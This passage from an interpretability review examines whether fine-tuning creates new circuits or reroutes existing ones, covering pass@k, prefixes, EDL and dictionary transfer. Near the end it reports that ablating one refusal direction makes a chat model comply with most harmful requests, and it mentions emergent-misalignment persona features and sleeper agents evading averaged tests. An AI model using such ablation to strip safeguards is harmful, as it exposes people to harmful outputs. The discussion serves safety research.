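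They then gave the results to a language model and asked it to work out what the training had been for. It identified the general aim for 91 per cent of the models. A version that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions. The traces were still readable when the researchers compared the narrowly trained models with base models instead of chat models, even though that comparison also included all the changes from chat training. Chat training by itself left little or no detectable trace of this kind.

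The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. The training examples all share a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the difference direction, the models predicted their training data less well, but two of the three models predicted unrelated text better. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace, even at one ordinary example for every ten narrow ones, though the models sometimes learned the false facts less well.

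A constant trace of this kind could be mistaken for a new feature, since it appears on inputs where the base model has nothing similar. But the researchers could translate it into words such as "culinary", which suggests that the model was keeping a familiar concept active. Success on narrowly trained models is weak evidence of how many real changes a method would miss after ordinary training, which has many aims and varied data.

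## Tests that could separate new circuits from rerouted ones

A list of exclusive features, changed edges or changed weights shows that two models differ, but not whether training built new circuits or uncovered existing ones. A test for that needs a rule for deciding between the two from a measurement. It also needs a null comparison, a case where training built nothing, to measure how often the test gives a false positive.

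### Giving the base model more attempts

The simplest test uses only outputs. Researchers give the trained model a few attempts at each problem and the base model many more, then count the problems each solves at least once, a score called pass@k for k attempts. If the base model still fails with a much larger k, they conclude that training added something. Yue and colleagues argued from such comparisons that RL mostly draws out existing ability.

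Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found the opposite in a setting where they could check every step. They invented a rewriting system with 20 letters, in which each letter expands into one or more strings. No two expansions are the same, so each can contract back to only one letter. A small transformer learned the rules from random chains of single expansions and contractions. RL then rewarded it for contracting a long word back to the letter it came from within 256 tokens. If the model contracts one string at a time, only the easiest problems fit within that limit, and each further level of difficulty needs one more contraction.

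With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of the 16 easiest problems and none of the 32 at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model could solve problems at those levels in 16 attempts. It had learned to write macros, which do several contractions at once and did not appear in the pretraining text. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", a macro can contract "bae" straight to "a". Macros became common after about 5,000 training steps, and by the end most of the macros the model wrote were ones it had used at earlier checkpoints.

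Two controls help explain where the macros came from. In the first, the researchers trained the same model only on its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, then levelled off. It tried many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. The researchers' RL method, GRPO, also uses the failures. If n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and a shortcut appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures, GRPO makes the shortcut more likely when k₊/n is larger than k₋/(G − n). Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, while training on successes alone trains the model to copy it.

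In the second control, the researchers changed the pretraining text so that contractions rarely followed one another. RL then never reliably found macros, even when the text contained as many contractions overall as the pretraining text of a model that did find them. The researchers conclude that the base model supplies ingredients and RL builds procedures from them.

They repeated the main test on Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, which had to simplify circuits of logic gates. They replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach the model what the gates did and how to eliminate one at a time. The SFT model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit the token limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the four longer levels with 16 attempts, and all of these solutions used a valid macro.

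One macro simplifies X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) to X, where ⊕ is XOR, because Y ⊕ Y is always 0. RL had required this macro and one other, and the model applied them in all 42 test circuits where they fit. It also applied a third macro, which training had never required, in 7 of 9 circuits. All three remove a part that always has the same value. The model never used a different kind of simplification, (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X, though that rule fit 11 circuits.

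The results show that RL made these solutions easy to obtain, but not how the model produces them. To write X directly, the model has to work out Y ⊕ Y and use the result without writing it down. Training may have linked an old circuit for one elimination to an old circuit for the next, or built a feature that detects the whole pattern. Qwen may also have been able to skip steps all along, and the SFT examples, which eliminated one gate at a time, may have discouraged it from doing so. The researchers examined only the written solutions, which would look the same in all three cases.

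The last possibility remains open because the comparison used the SFT model rather than the original Qwen. A stricter null comparison would explain the gates to the original model in its prompt and count how often it skips a step.

A low success rate can also come from several steps that are each only moderately unlikely. Suppose a solution has four steps and the base model takes each with a probability of 10 per cent. The model then produces the full solution once in 10,000 attempts, and has about a 10 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 1,024. If training raises the probability of each step to 90 per cent, the model produces the solution in 66 per cent of attempts, although the base model could already take every step.

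### Imitating the training without changing the weights

Another test is to find the smallest intervention that makes the base model behave like the trained model without changing the base model's weights. Researchers can try a written prompt, then a soft prefix (a few learned vectors placed before the input, which need not correspond to any words), then a steering direction added to the activations. If one of these small interventions reproduces the change, this suggests the circuit was already in the base model. Cross-model patching is a larger intervention of the same kind, since it brings in activations from the trained model.

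Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give an argument for this rule. An attention head divides its attention among all the tokens it can see, and the shares add up to 1. A prefix takes some of that attention for itself. With a prefix, the head's output becomes

(1 − α) o + Σ α_j v_j,

where o is the output without the prefix, v_j is what the head copies from prefix vector j, α_j is that vector's share of attention, and α is the sum of those shares. Suppose a head splits its attention 60, 30 and 10 per cent among three words. If the prefix takes half, the words get 30, 15 and 5 per cent. The head still attends to the first word twice as much as to the second, and the prefix has only added some fixed vectors to its output. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can elicit and combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a task that needs new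 attention patterns. In their experiments, fine-tuning the same number of parameters could teach such a task. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) reaches a related result for single-layer transformers, using two examples that share a token.

A successful prefix does not always mean rerouting, and a failed one does not always mean a new mechanism.

A prefix can fail for reasons other than missing skills. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, report that prefixes change attention patterns substantially in deep language models, where a vector added in one layer affects what the next layer reads. They attribute the weakness of prefixes to competition for attention instead. A long prefix draws attention away from the input, and a short one has little effect on a long input. When they moved the prefix's contribution outside this competition, it beat ordinary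 prefixes by an average of 29.4 percentage points across six tests with few examples, and beat LoRA by 8.1. But their replacement adds a trainable matrix to each attention layer, so it is close to changing the weights.

Another problem with written prompts is that a failed search doesn't show that no prompt would work. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also prove that prompts much shorter than the task rarely help, and that prompts much longer than the task tend to produce the same answer to every question of a given length.

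The rule can also treat a modest change as a new mechanism. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a new coin of random bias for each sequence. The networks learned to estimate the bias from the flips so far, and a prefix works like a set of earlier flips. A soft prefix of six vectors was enough for optimal predictions on a coin with a bias of 0.2. But no prefix was optimal when the bias could be either 0.2 or 0.8, because earlier flips push the estimate towards one bias and this task requires tracking both. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both learned the task. The network could already predict either coin, and needed only a different starting assumption about which coins were likely.

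A prefix can also succeed without eliciting a skill the model learned in pretraining. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a single learned vector can make the model give any chosen response to each possible input token. The vector stores the response to each token as a separate number, so the prefix is itself the lookup table. Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prefixes for a transformer with random weights, which had no learned skill to elicit. It predicted coin flips quite well, though not optimally, and got much worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning. An untrained network of the same size is therefore a useful baseline. If a prefix works nearly as well there, its success in the base model is little evidence of a skill learned in pretraining.

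A steering direction is smaller than most soft prefixes. Gupta and colleagues' single direction made a base model follow misleading cues about as often as the SFT model trained from it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues found a direction for each of several kinds of reasoning step and added these directions to a base model as it solved mathematics problems. This closed up to 91 per cent of the gap to a model trained to reason at length, while steering only about 12 per cent of the tokens. They conclude that the training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. However, their system used the trained model to choose which direction to add and when. The base model could carry out the steps, but a circuit that recognises when each step is needed might still be new.

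### Whether the update uses the base model's directions

A third test compares the directions in the trained weights with those in the base weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, took the strongest singular directions of each trained matrix and looked for similar ones in the base matrix. They call a strong direction without a close match an intruder dimension. LoRA produced intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning did not, even when both did equally well on the task. The same ability can therefore look new or old on this test depending on the training method. Changing the strength of intruder dimensions after training showed that they caused forgetting, so they seem to matter more for what a model loses than for what it gains.

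The right control is a training run with no consistent behaviour to learn, such as Altaf's run on preferences with half the answers swapped. Intruder dimensions that also appear in such a run can't be evidence of a new mechanism.

Superposition causes a more basic problem because it makes the test detect large changes, whether the connections are new or old. In the toy network with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 stored connections, the matrix already uses every direction to some extent, and its strongest singular direction has a strength of about 6.6. By a standard result on random matrices, a new connection stands out as its own singular direction only if its strength is above about 3.6, more than three times that of a stored connection. But raising a stored connection from 1 to 6 also creates an intruder dimension, because no singular direction of the base matrix lines up with a single stored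 connection.

Neuroscientists use a similar criterion for learning in brains. Sadtler and colleagues (2014) had monkeys move a cursor through a device that read the activity of neurons in the motor cortex. The neurons tended to vary together, so their activity mostly stayed within a few of the many dimensions it could have used. When the researchers changed how the device turned activity into movement, the monkeys could adapt within hours if the new mapping relied on their usual patterns of activity, but had much more difficulty if it required other patterns. Golub and colleagues (2018) found that after such learning the monkeys used the same set of patterns but paired them with different intended movements, which is a fairly clear case of rerouting. The criterion is harder to use under superposition, because the activations of a network with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions can fill the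 entire space. Researchers would have to check whether training produced new combinations of features, and with only ten features active at a time there are already about 10³³ possible combinations.

### Removing the base model's features

Researchers can also take a feature or mechanism that the base model already had, remove it from the trained model, and see whether the new behaviour survives. If it doesn't, the behaviour depends on that older component. Gupta and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they reset eight attention heads, with random heads as a control.

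That comparison is necessary but not sufficient. Li and Subramani's results suggest that researchers should also remove mechanisms that matter for other tasks. They should also check that the model can still do unrelated tasks, because if everything else fails too, the behaviour's failure is not evidence about its own mechanism.

Even with these controls, failure is weak evidence of rerouting, because almost any new circuit will read some old features, such as those that identify words, and will fail without them. In the toy network, suppose training raises the weight from input feature i to output feature j from 0.1 to 1. Removing feature i from the stream destroys this connection. But if we remove the stored connection from feature i to its original output, the weight to j changes by only about 0.03. The new behaviour depends on the old feature but barely on the old connection, so the result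 depends on which one we remove.

The result is more informative if the behaviour survives the removal of every mechanism that the base model used for the task, because the trained model must then have another route. That route may still be an old one that earlier searches missed. Searching the base model with a penalty for reusing known edges, like Chen and colleagues', might find it.

For the logic circuits, researchers could remove the features that the SFT model uses to work out that Y ⊕ Y is 0, and then test the macros. If the macros failed while other skills still worked, the macros would probably be using the old single-step circuit. If the macros still worked, RL must have found a different way of doing the same step.

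### Counting the information that training supplied

Petrov and colleagues' lookup table suggests measuring interventions in bits. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 310 bits. A single soft prefix vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can contain up to 65,536 bits. The vector can therefore supply about 200 times as much information as the prompt, though both look like small interventions.

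One general measure of how much training added is the number of bits needed, given the base model, to specify a model that behaves like the trained one. The size in bits of any prompt, prefix or LoRA that makes the base model behave this way is an upper limit. The exact figure is the length of the shortest description, which nobody can compute in general.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a quantity that researchers can compute from a training log. Suppose a model trains on n examples, each an input with a label. Its loss on a label, in bits, is the length of the message needed to send that label to someone who has the same model and the same input. If both people train their copies on each label after sending it, later labels take fewer bits. Excess description length (EDL) is

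EDL = Σ ℓ_i − nL,

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it and L is the final model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose a model trains on 100 yes-or-no questions, and its loss starts at 1 bit per question and ends at 0.1. If the loss drops to 0.1 after five questions, the total is 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 bits, and EDL is 14.5 − (100 × 0.1) = 4.5 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 100 questions, the total is 55 bits and EDL is 45. The starting and final losses are the same in both cases, but the second model needed ten times as much information. Donoway and colleagues associate the first pattern with elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has, and the second with teaching.

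Random labels provide the null comparison. The model may memorise them, but this doesn't help with new examples, so EDL stays near zero. In another experiment, a model was taught the necessary skill before being measured on a related task. The task then looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the amount of information that marked the threshold fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is a valuable check because it was already known which model had the skill.

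They report other differences between the two cases:

| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the dataset grows | Falls throughout | Rises at first |
| Bits per trained parameter at which small adapters fall behind full fine-tuning | About 0.01 to 0.1 | More than 1 |

EDL has several weaknesses as a test for new circuits. It depends on the training method, so a higher learning rate can change the result even when what the model lacked is the same. Learning an answer format can produce a burst of apparent learning, so the researchers recommend scoring only the answer itself. A rule that matters for only one input in a thousand contributes little to the average. The analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning and would need to be extended to apply to Abdulsalam and colleagues' RL runs. Most importantly, Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures improvement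 in prediction and doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. Eliciting an old circuit that is hard to trigger could take more bits than building a simple new one.

### One network, seven verdicts

We can compare the tests on the toy network because we know what each change to it does. We use three changes, each of which adds 0.9 to one connection. The first raises an accidental weight between two existing features from 0.1 to 1. The second raises a stored connection from 1 to 1.9. The third also raises a weight from 0.1 to 1, but that weight connects a new input direction, which matches none of the 10,000 existing features, to an existing output feature. These results come from calculations, not from published experiments.

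| Test | Accidental weight, 0.1 to 1 | Stored connection, 1 to 1.9 | New input direction, 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of components | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| List of edges between old features, cut-off 0.5 | New | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| 16 attempts against 1,024 | New | New | New |
| Steering on prompts with the relevant input | Rerouting | Rerouting | Rerouting |
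| Intruder dimensions | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Removing any one old input feature | Rerouting | Rerouting | New |
| Extra description, given the base model | About 27 bits | About 13 bits | About 2,800 bits |

For the behaviour test, suppose each unit of the output feature adds 10 to the logit of the right answer (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities). Adding 0.9 to the connection then multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 8,100. If the trained model is right half the time, the base model is right about once in 8,100 attempts, and has a 12 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The same is true of all three changes, including the one that only strengthens a stored connection.

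Steering fails to separate them for a different reason. Adding the output feature's direction to the activations gives the right answer on prompts that contain the relevant input, but it would do the same on every other prompt, where the trained model would not respond. A better test includes prompts without the relevant input, but a single fixed direction then fails in all three cases. To succeed, the intervention must detect the input before it adds the direction, which means implementing the connection itself.

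The edge list shows the first change but not the third, because it includes only the old features, and each overlaps so little with the new direction that its weight changes by about 0.03. To detect the third change, researchers would first have to find the new feature, for example with a crosscoder.

The bit counts come from the number of possibilities. There are 100 million pairs of features, so identifying the pair that training connected takes log₂(100,000,000), or about 27 bits, plus a few for the strength. Identifying one of the 10,000 stored connections takes about 13 bits. Specifying a new direction in 1,000 dimensions to a similarity of 0.99 takes about 2,800 bits. If the training data were yes-or-no labels, the model would need at least 2,800 of them to learn an arbitrary new direction that precisely.

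EDL would give a different count for the first change. If the labels are output features and the base model gives each one equal probability for input i, the first example takes about 13 bits, half of 27, because EDL encodes only the label, not the input. If the model needs ten examples to learn the connection, EDL could be ten times as large, even though training built the same connection.

These tests answer different questions, so a majority vote among them would not make sense. A developer can give the base model more attempts to learn whether extra sampling could have replaced the training. If an easily found prompt or steering direction produces the behaviour, a safety evaluator learns that someone with few resources might be able to unlock it, which matters whether or not the circuit is new. This is one of Donoway and colleagues' reasons for distinguishing elicitation from teaching.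 Removing old features shows whether an account of those features is still relevant to the new behaviour, and intruder dimensions show which changes are large compared with the rest of a matrix.

The bit count comes closest to answering the original question because it distinguishes all three changes, but it gives a number rather than a yes or no. Some new features also take very few bits to describe. A direction that is an equal mixture of two old features takes only about 26 bits to name. Once we have described Newgas's Scrabble attribute, the shifted elephant direction takes about 16 bits, because we need only name the animal and the attribute. The count also depends on having a good list of the base model's features. Without one, we would have to describe the first change as a million small changes to individual weights, which would take millions of bits.

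## Using base-model explanations on trained models

Researchers who have explained a base model must start again after each round of further training unless part of the old explanation still holds. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training feature dictionaries for a large model costs more than training the model itself. Mapping circuits requires repeated searches. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property from a model's activations, need less compute but require labelled examples.

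Suppose researchers explain a model's refusals by saying that harmful requests activate feature h, h raises feature r, and r produces a refusal. Each of these three steps can carry over or fail separately.

| Part of the explanation | What would break it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Features: the directions for h and r | Training turns the directions, or adds features missing from the old dictionary | Rebuild the trained model's activations from the old dictionary and measure the error |
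| Connection: h raises r | Training changes the weights between them, or opens another route to r | Patch h in both models and compare the effect on r |
| Condition: h is active on harmful requests | Training changes the layers that feed h | Run both models on the same prompts and compare when h is active |

### Reusing dictionaries and probes

Features have the best record of transferring from base models to trained ones. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained dictionaries on the middle layer of base models and used them to rebuild the activations of the chat versions. For Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, putting the rebuilt activations into the chat model gave almost the same loss as using a dictionary trained on the chat model.

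The test had two weaknesses. The researchers measured loss against a very poor baseline, setting the whole activation to zero. That raised Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so a dictionary that raised it to 2.13 would still count as recovering 95 per cent of the loss. Most of the test text was also ordinary web text without chat formatting. On a small set of the chat model's answers to instructions, both dictionaries did worse, though their scores remained close.

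Transfer failed completely for Gemma v1 2B, whose chat weights are unusually different from its base weights. In every model, the base dictionaries also failed on the fewer than 1 per cent of activations with extreme lengths, which occur mainly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. Kissane and colleagues fixed this in Mistral by continuing to train the base dictionary on 5 million tokens from the chat model. The resulting dictionary was about as accurate as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, but they did not check whether its features were equally easy to interpret.

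*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, at three depths in each, and separated the effect of the text from the effect of the training. It measured the share of the activations' variance that a base dictionary leaves unexplained. Switching from web text to chat text in the base model raised this share by about 5 per cent, and switching to the chat model as well added another 2 to 3 per cent. So most of the loss came from using the dictionary on unfamiliar text, and a dictionary trained partly on conversations might avoid much of it. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which the paper attributes to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

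*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* is more pessimistic, claiming that dictionaries transfer poorly and researchers must train one for every model and layer. The disagreement is partly about how much error is acceptable. The survey cites a finding that replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction can reduce its performance to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. An old dictionary can therefore work nearly as well as a new one while both miss much of what the model does.

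Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features. Their evidence comes from the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens on which the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On those tokens, the base dictionary's error in reconstructing the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance between the two activations, so the dictionary captured something specific to the chat model. Only 10 to 50 per cent of the features active in either model were active in both.

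However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that no feature is new. Each dictionary has 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions and can use 100 of them at once, so it can approximate many new directions by combining old ones. New features could also be in the part the dictionary leaves unexplained.

Their study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B shows how features can carry over to a trained model even when the conditions that activate them change. They subtracted the chat model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, which gives a direction that controls refusal. They then tried to build this direction from the 64 base-dictionary features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounted for about a quarter of the direction's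 squared length. Yet removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses from 100 to about 10 per cent, as much as removing the refusal direction itself. Adding it made the model refuse about half of all harmless requests.

When they instead chose the 64 features that responded most selectively in the base model, removing the combination left about 70 per cent of responses safe, and adding it caused almost no refusals. Only 5 features appeared in both sets. A researcher who predicted the chat model's refusal features from the base model's responses would therefore have got 59 of 64 wrong, even with a dictionary that described the features reasonably well. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because the chat model received its usual chat format and the base model a plainer one.

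The evidence is thinner for reasoning models. Galichin and colleagues cite Ward and colleagues, who found that reasoning training amplified a backtracking direction already present in the base model. Hu and colleagues' work with transcoder adapters suggests that the conditions may have changed in reasoning models too.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and applied it to conversations with versions of the model that had been trained further. According to Galichin and colleagues, this work found features for a misaligned persona in the base model that grew stronger when developers fine-tuned it on harmful content. Such a dictionary is well suited to finding old features that training amplifies, but it cannot list a feature that the base model lacked.

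Training can break a probe more easily than the feature it reads. Suppose a probe measures the activation along one direction, giving 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, and flags anything above 0.5. If training turns the feature's direction by 17 degrees, the reading when the property is present falls only to 0.96. But if training adds a constant 0.6 along the probe's direction to every activation, the readings become 1.6 and 0.6, and the probe flags everything. Minder and colleagues found similar constant shifts in narrowly trained models. The probe would still score every example with the property above every example without it, so a few labelled examples from the trained model would be enough to move the threshold to 1.1.

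A simple correction can sometimes let explanations transfer between quite different models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between the residual streams of models of different sizes to carry dictionaries from one to the other. Starting from a carried-over dictionary reduced the compute needed to train the larger model's dictionary. If this works between separately trained models, it should be easier between a base model and the model trained from it, but the larger differences that a map hides might be what someone studying the effects of training wants to see.

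### How far circuits move during fine-tuning

Base-model explanations of connections have held up less well after training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks circuits through SFT in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to test the common practice of finding a task's circuit, freezing everything else, and training only the circuit. This works only if the circuit found before training is still the right one afterwards.

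Their components were the weight matrices inside attention heads and MLP layers. For each connection between two of them, they measured the effect I, the absolute change in the model's output scores when they patched that connection. They then defined two quantities. Circuit distance adds up the changes in effect over all connections:

CD = Σ |I_before − I_after|,

scaled by the largest effect observed. Circuit stability compares two searches of the same model. The researchers drew two random samples, each a fifth of the task's examples, ranked the connections by effect in each, and computed the correlation between the rankings. A stability of 1 means that both samples gave the same order.

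In most experiments, the researchers trained the model on a target task while a second objective kept its answers to general science questions stable. The next table gives results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 0.00001. The last two rows include only examples that the model had answered correctly before training.

| Target task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
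|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Copying repeated sequences | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Completing facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Film-review sentiment, already correct | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Choosing a pronoun, already correct | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Attention circuits moved more than MLP circuits in every row except the last. Chen and colleagues connect this with a common view that attention heads carry skills, such as copying, while MLP layers store knowledge. They suggest that knowledge is harder to move because MLP layers have many more parameters. The attention circuit for copying moved almost as far without the second objective (1.43) as it did in a matching run with one extra task (1.45), so the second objective was not the main cause of the movement.

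Circuits moved even on tasks the model had already mastered, but accuracy on those examples fell by 3 to 7 percentage points during training. The examples were chosen because the model got them all right, so accuracy on them could not improve. Part of the movement may therefore be damage to a circuit rather than its relocation.

Circuit distance can also be the same for a strengthened circuit and a partly replaced one. Suppose a circuit has 100 connections, each with an effect of 0.01. If training makes every connection 50% stronger, the distance before scaling is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. If training instead replaces 25 of the connections with 25 others of equal effect, the distance is 25 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.01, which is also 0.5. Only the second change would make the base model's circuit wrong about which connections matter.

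Sampling noise may also contribute to the distances. In the table, every attention distance above 1.5 goes with a stability below 0.7, and every smaller one with a stability above 0.8. Some of the measured movement is therefore probably noise, but Chen and colleagues report no resampling control, meaning the distance between two searches of unchanged weights. Attention and MLP distances are also hard to compare because Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads and only 32 MLP layers, and a sum over more connections is larger even if each one changes equally. This doesn't affect comparisons between tasks, in which attention circuits moved further for copying than for facts.

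### Choosing which weights to train

Chen and colleagues tested whether the base model's circuit could guide training by training only the 800 components that a search had picked out in that model. They compared this with training 800 random components, with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices, and with training everything. Both restricted runs beat full training on arithmetic, but the located components did no better than the random ones. The researchers conclude that a circuit located before training doesn't match the one that training produces, so freezing everything outside it also freezes parts that the model will need.

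They supported this diagnosis with a second run, in which they fine-tuned the model normally, found the circuit in the result, then went back to the starting weights and trained only that circuit. This worked substantially better on arithmetic. The method is impractical because it requires finishing the training that the circuit was supposed to guide, but the result suggests that it matters which weights are trained. Mukherjee and colleagues' frozen-weight experiment relied on the same kind of hindsight.

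Other evidence for the lag is weaker. Chen and colleagues report that located components overtook random ones once the circuit grew to 3,000 or 3,500 components, nearly 80 per cent of the total, but accuracy on arithmetic stayed between 71 and 76 per cent at every size for both strategies. They also suggest that locating a circuit seems to help in published work because that work mostly concerns stored facts, whose circuits barely move. When they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, it gave wrong answers 73.6 per cent of the time with located components and 71.6 per cent with random ones. When they trained it to unlearn the copying skill, the figures were 95.5 and 95.2 per cent. Locating the circuit therefore helped more with facts than with the skill, as predicted, but the difference was small.

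Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Prakash also led the entity-tracking study, and the new method relies on its finding that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits. The researchers applied it to four models that had already been through instruction training, using templated school mathematics problems:

1. Collect a right and a wrong solution to the same problem from the same model.
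2. Feed in the wrong solution one token at a time, letting the model finish from each point, until a token turns a right final answer into a wrong one. In one example about absent pupils, the model went wrong by writing "no" after "but" where it should have written "the".
3. Learn which attention heads and neurons, when their output doubles, most favour the right token over the wrong one.
4. Train only those parts, for 50 steps, to prefer the right token.

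Training 0.17 per cent of the parts raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 80.7 to 88.1 per cent. Gemma-2-2B had the largest gain, 11.4 points, from training 1.59 per cent of the parts. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed.

But the researchers also ran the method without step 3, allowing every part to change:

| Model | Gain, located parts only | Gain, all parts | Gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
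| Gemma-2-9B | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

Finding the circuit made little difference to accuracy and did not clearly reduce side effects, which were small in most runs with or without it. Finding the token where the solution went wrong helped consistently, since a simpler rule that used the first token on which the two solutions differ gave smaller gains in all four models.

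The two studies are compatible. Prakash and colleagues show that training a tiny set of parts, chosen in advance, can produce most of a gain. They did not try a random set of the same size, the comparison that went against located circuits in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They also trained for only 50 steps, on problems that the models could often solve already, while Chen and colleagues trained for ten epochs, which gives a circuit much more time to move.

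The random control could also give different results in the two settings. Chen and colleagues trained about a fifth of all components, and a random fifth is likely to include many useful ones, whereas a random 0.17 per cent would probably include very few. If such a small random set matched the 7.4-point gain in Gemma-2-9B, the located circuit would have been no guide to training. If it gained far less, the base-model explanation would have correctly predicted where strengthening the model helps.

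### Shallow edits and safety training

If further training mostly leaves old mechanisms in place, explanations of a base model keep much of their value, but safety training may be fragile. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly makes "shallow edits" to existing representations and circuits, so training a model to be harmless "may be cheaply undone". On this argument, the base model learns a harmful ability from its pretraining text, and safety training changes when the model uses that ability without removing it. A second small change can then restore the old behaviour.

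The refusal experiment fits this account. Galichin and colleagues made a chat model comply with most harmful requests by removing one direction, without retraining, and they acknowledge that others could misuse the technique. This edit requires access to the model's activations, so the risk is most direct for models with public weights.

The claim that shallow edits are easy to undo needs more support, because the difficulty of reversing an edit depends on how easily someone can find the reversal as well as on the edit's size. Even if safety training had built an entirely new refusal circuit, removing a single direction would disable it just as easily if the circuit acted through that direction. A model is protected against this kind of attack if it lacks the harmful ability or has several independent safeguards, and knowing whether the refusal circuit is new doesn't establish either.

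Unlearning is meant to remove the ability itself. But a model that answers biology questions wrongly may still hold the knowledge, so accuracy alone can't show that the removal succeeded. If an explanation of the base model identified the mechanisms that supplied the knowledge, researchers could check whether those mechanisms still worked after unlearning. They would have to be more careful with refusal, because safety training deliberately changes the conditions under which old features are active, and an old explanation is least reliable about those conditions.

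### Measuring error instead of newness

Researchers could therefore ask how accurately the base model's explanation still predicts the effects of interventions on the trained model, instead of asking whether a circuit is new. No source here proposes exactly this replacement, but it follows naturally from Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

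Suppose an explanation predicts that intervention i has an effect p_i, and its measured effect in the trained model is e_i. One measure of error is

E = Σ (e_i − p_i)² / Σ e_i².

An explanation's error is 0 if every prediction is right, and 1 if it does no better than predicting that nothing has any effect. Its error on the trained model should be compared with its error on the base model and with the error of a new explanation of the trained model. If these were 0.25 and 0.30, and the old explanation had an error of 0.40 on the trained model, 0.10 of that error would come from reusing the old explanation, and a new one would have the other 0.30 too. Galichin and colleagues used this design but measured reconstruction instead of interventions.

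This approach avoids several difficulties. Researchers don't need to decide how strong a faint connection must be to count as present in the base model. They also don't need to find every valid circuit, because one explanation that predicts well is enough. And the error distinguishes the two changes that had the same circuit distance. Allowing one overall rescaling of the predictions separates them further:

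| Change to the 100 connections | Circuit distance | Error | Error after the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All become half as strong again | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 25 disappear and 25 others appear | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The measured error depends on which connections researchers intervene on. If training kept all 100 connections in the old explanation and added 25 equally strong ones, a test limited to the original 100 would find no error. To detect the new ones, researchers would have to treat the explanation as predicting zero effect everywhere else and test those predictions too, which would give an error of 0.2. In a large model, they could test only a sample of the other connections and might miss a small new circuit.

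As with EDL, averaging can hide failures on rare inputs. A sleeper agent could score almost perfectly on such a test unless the test prompts included its trigger. Researchers who care about rare behaviour would have to report the worst error on selected kinds of input as well as the average error.

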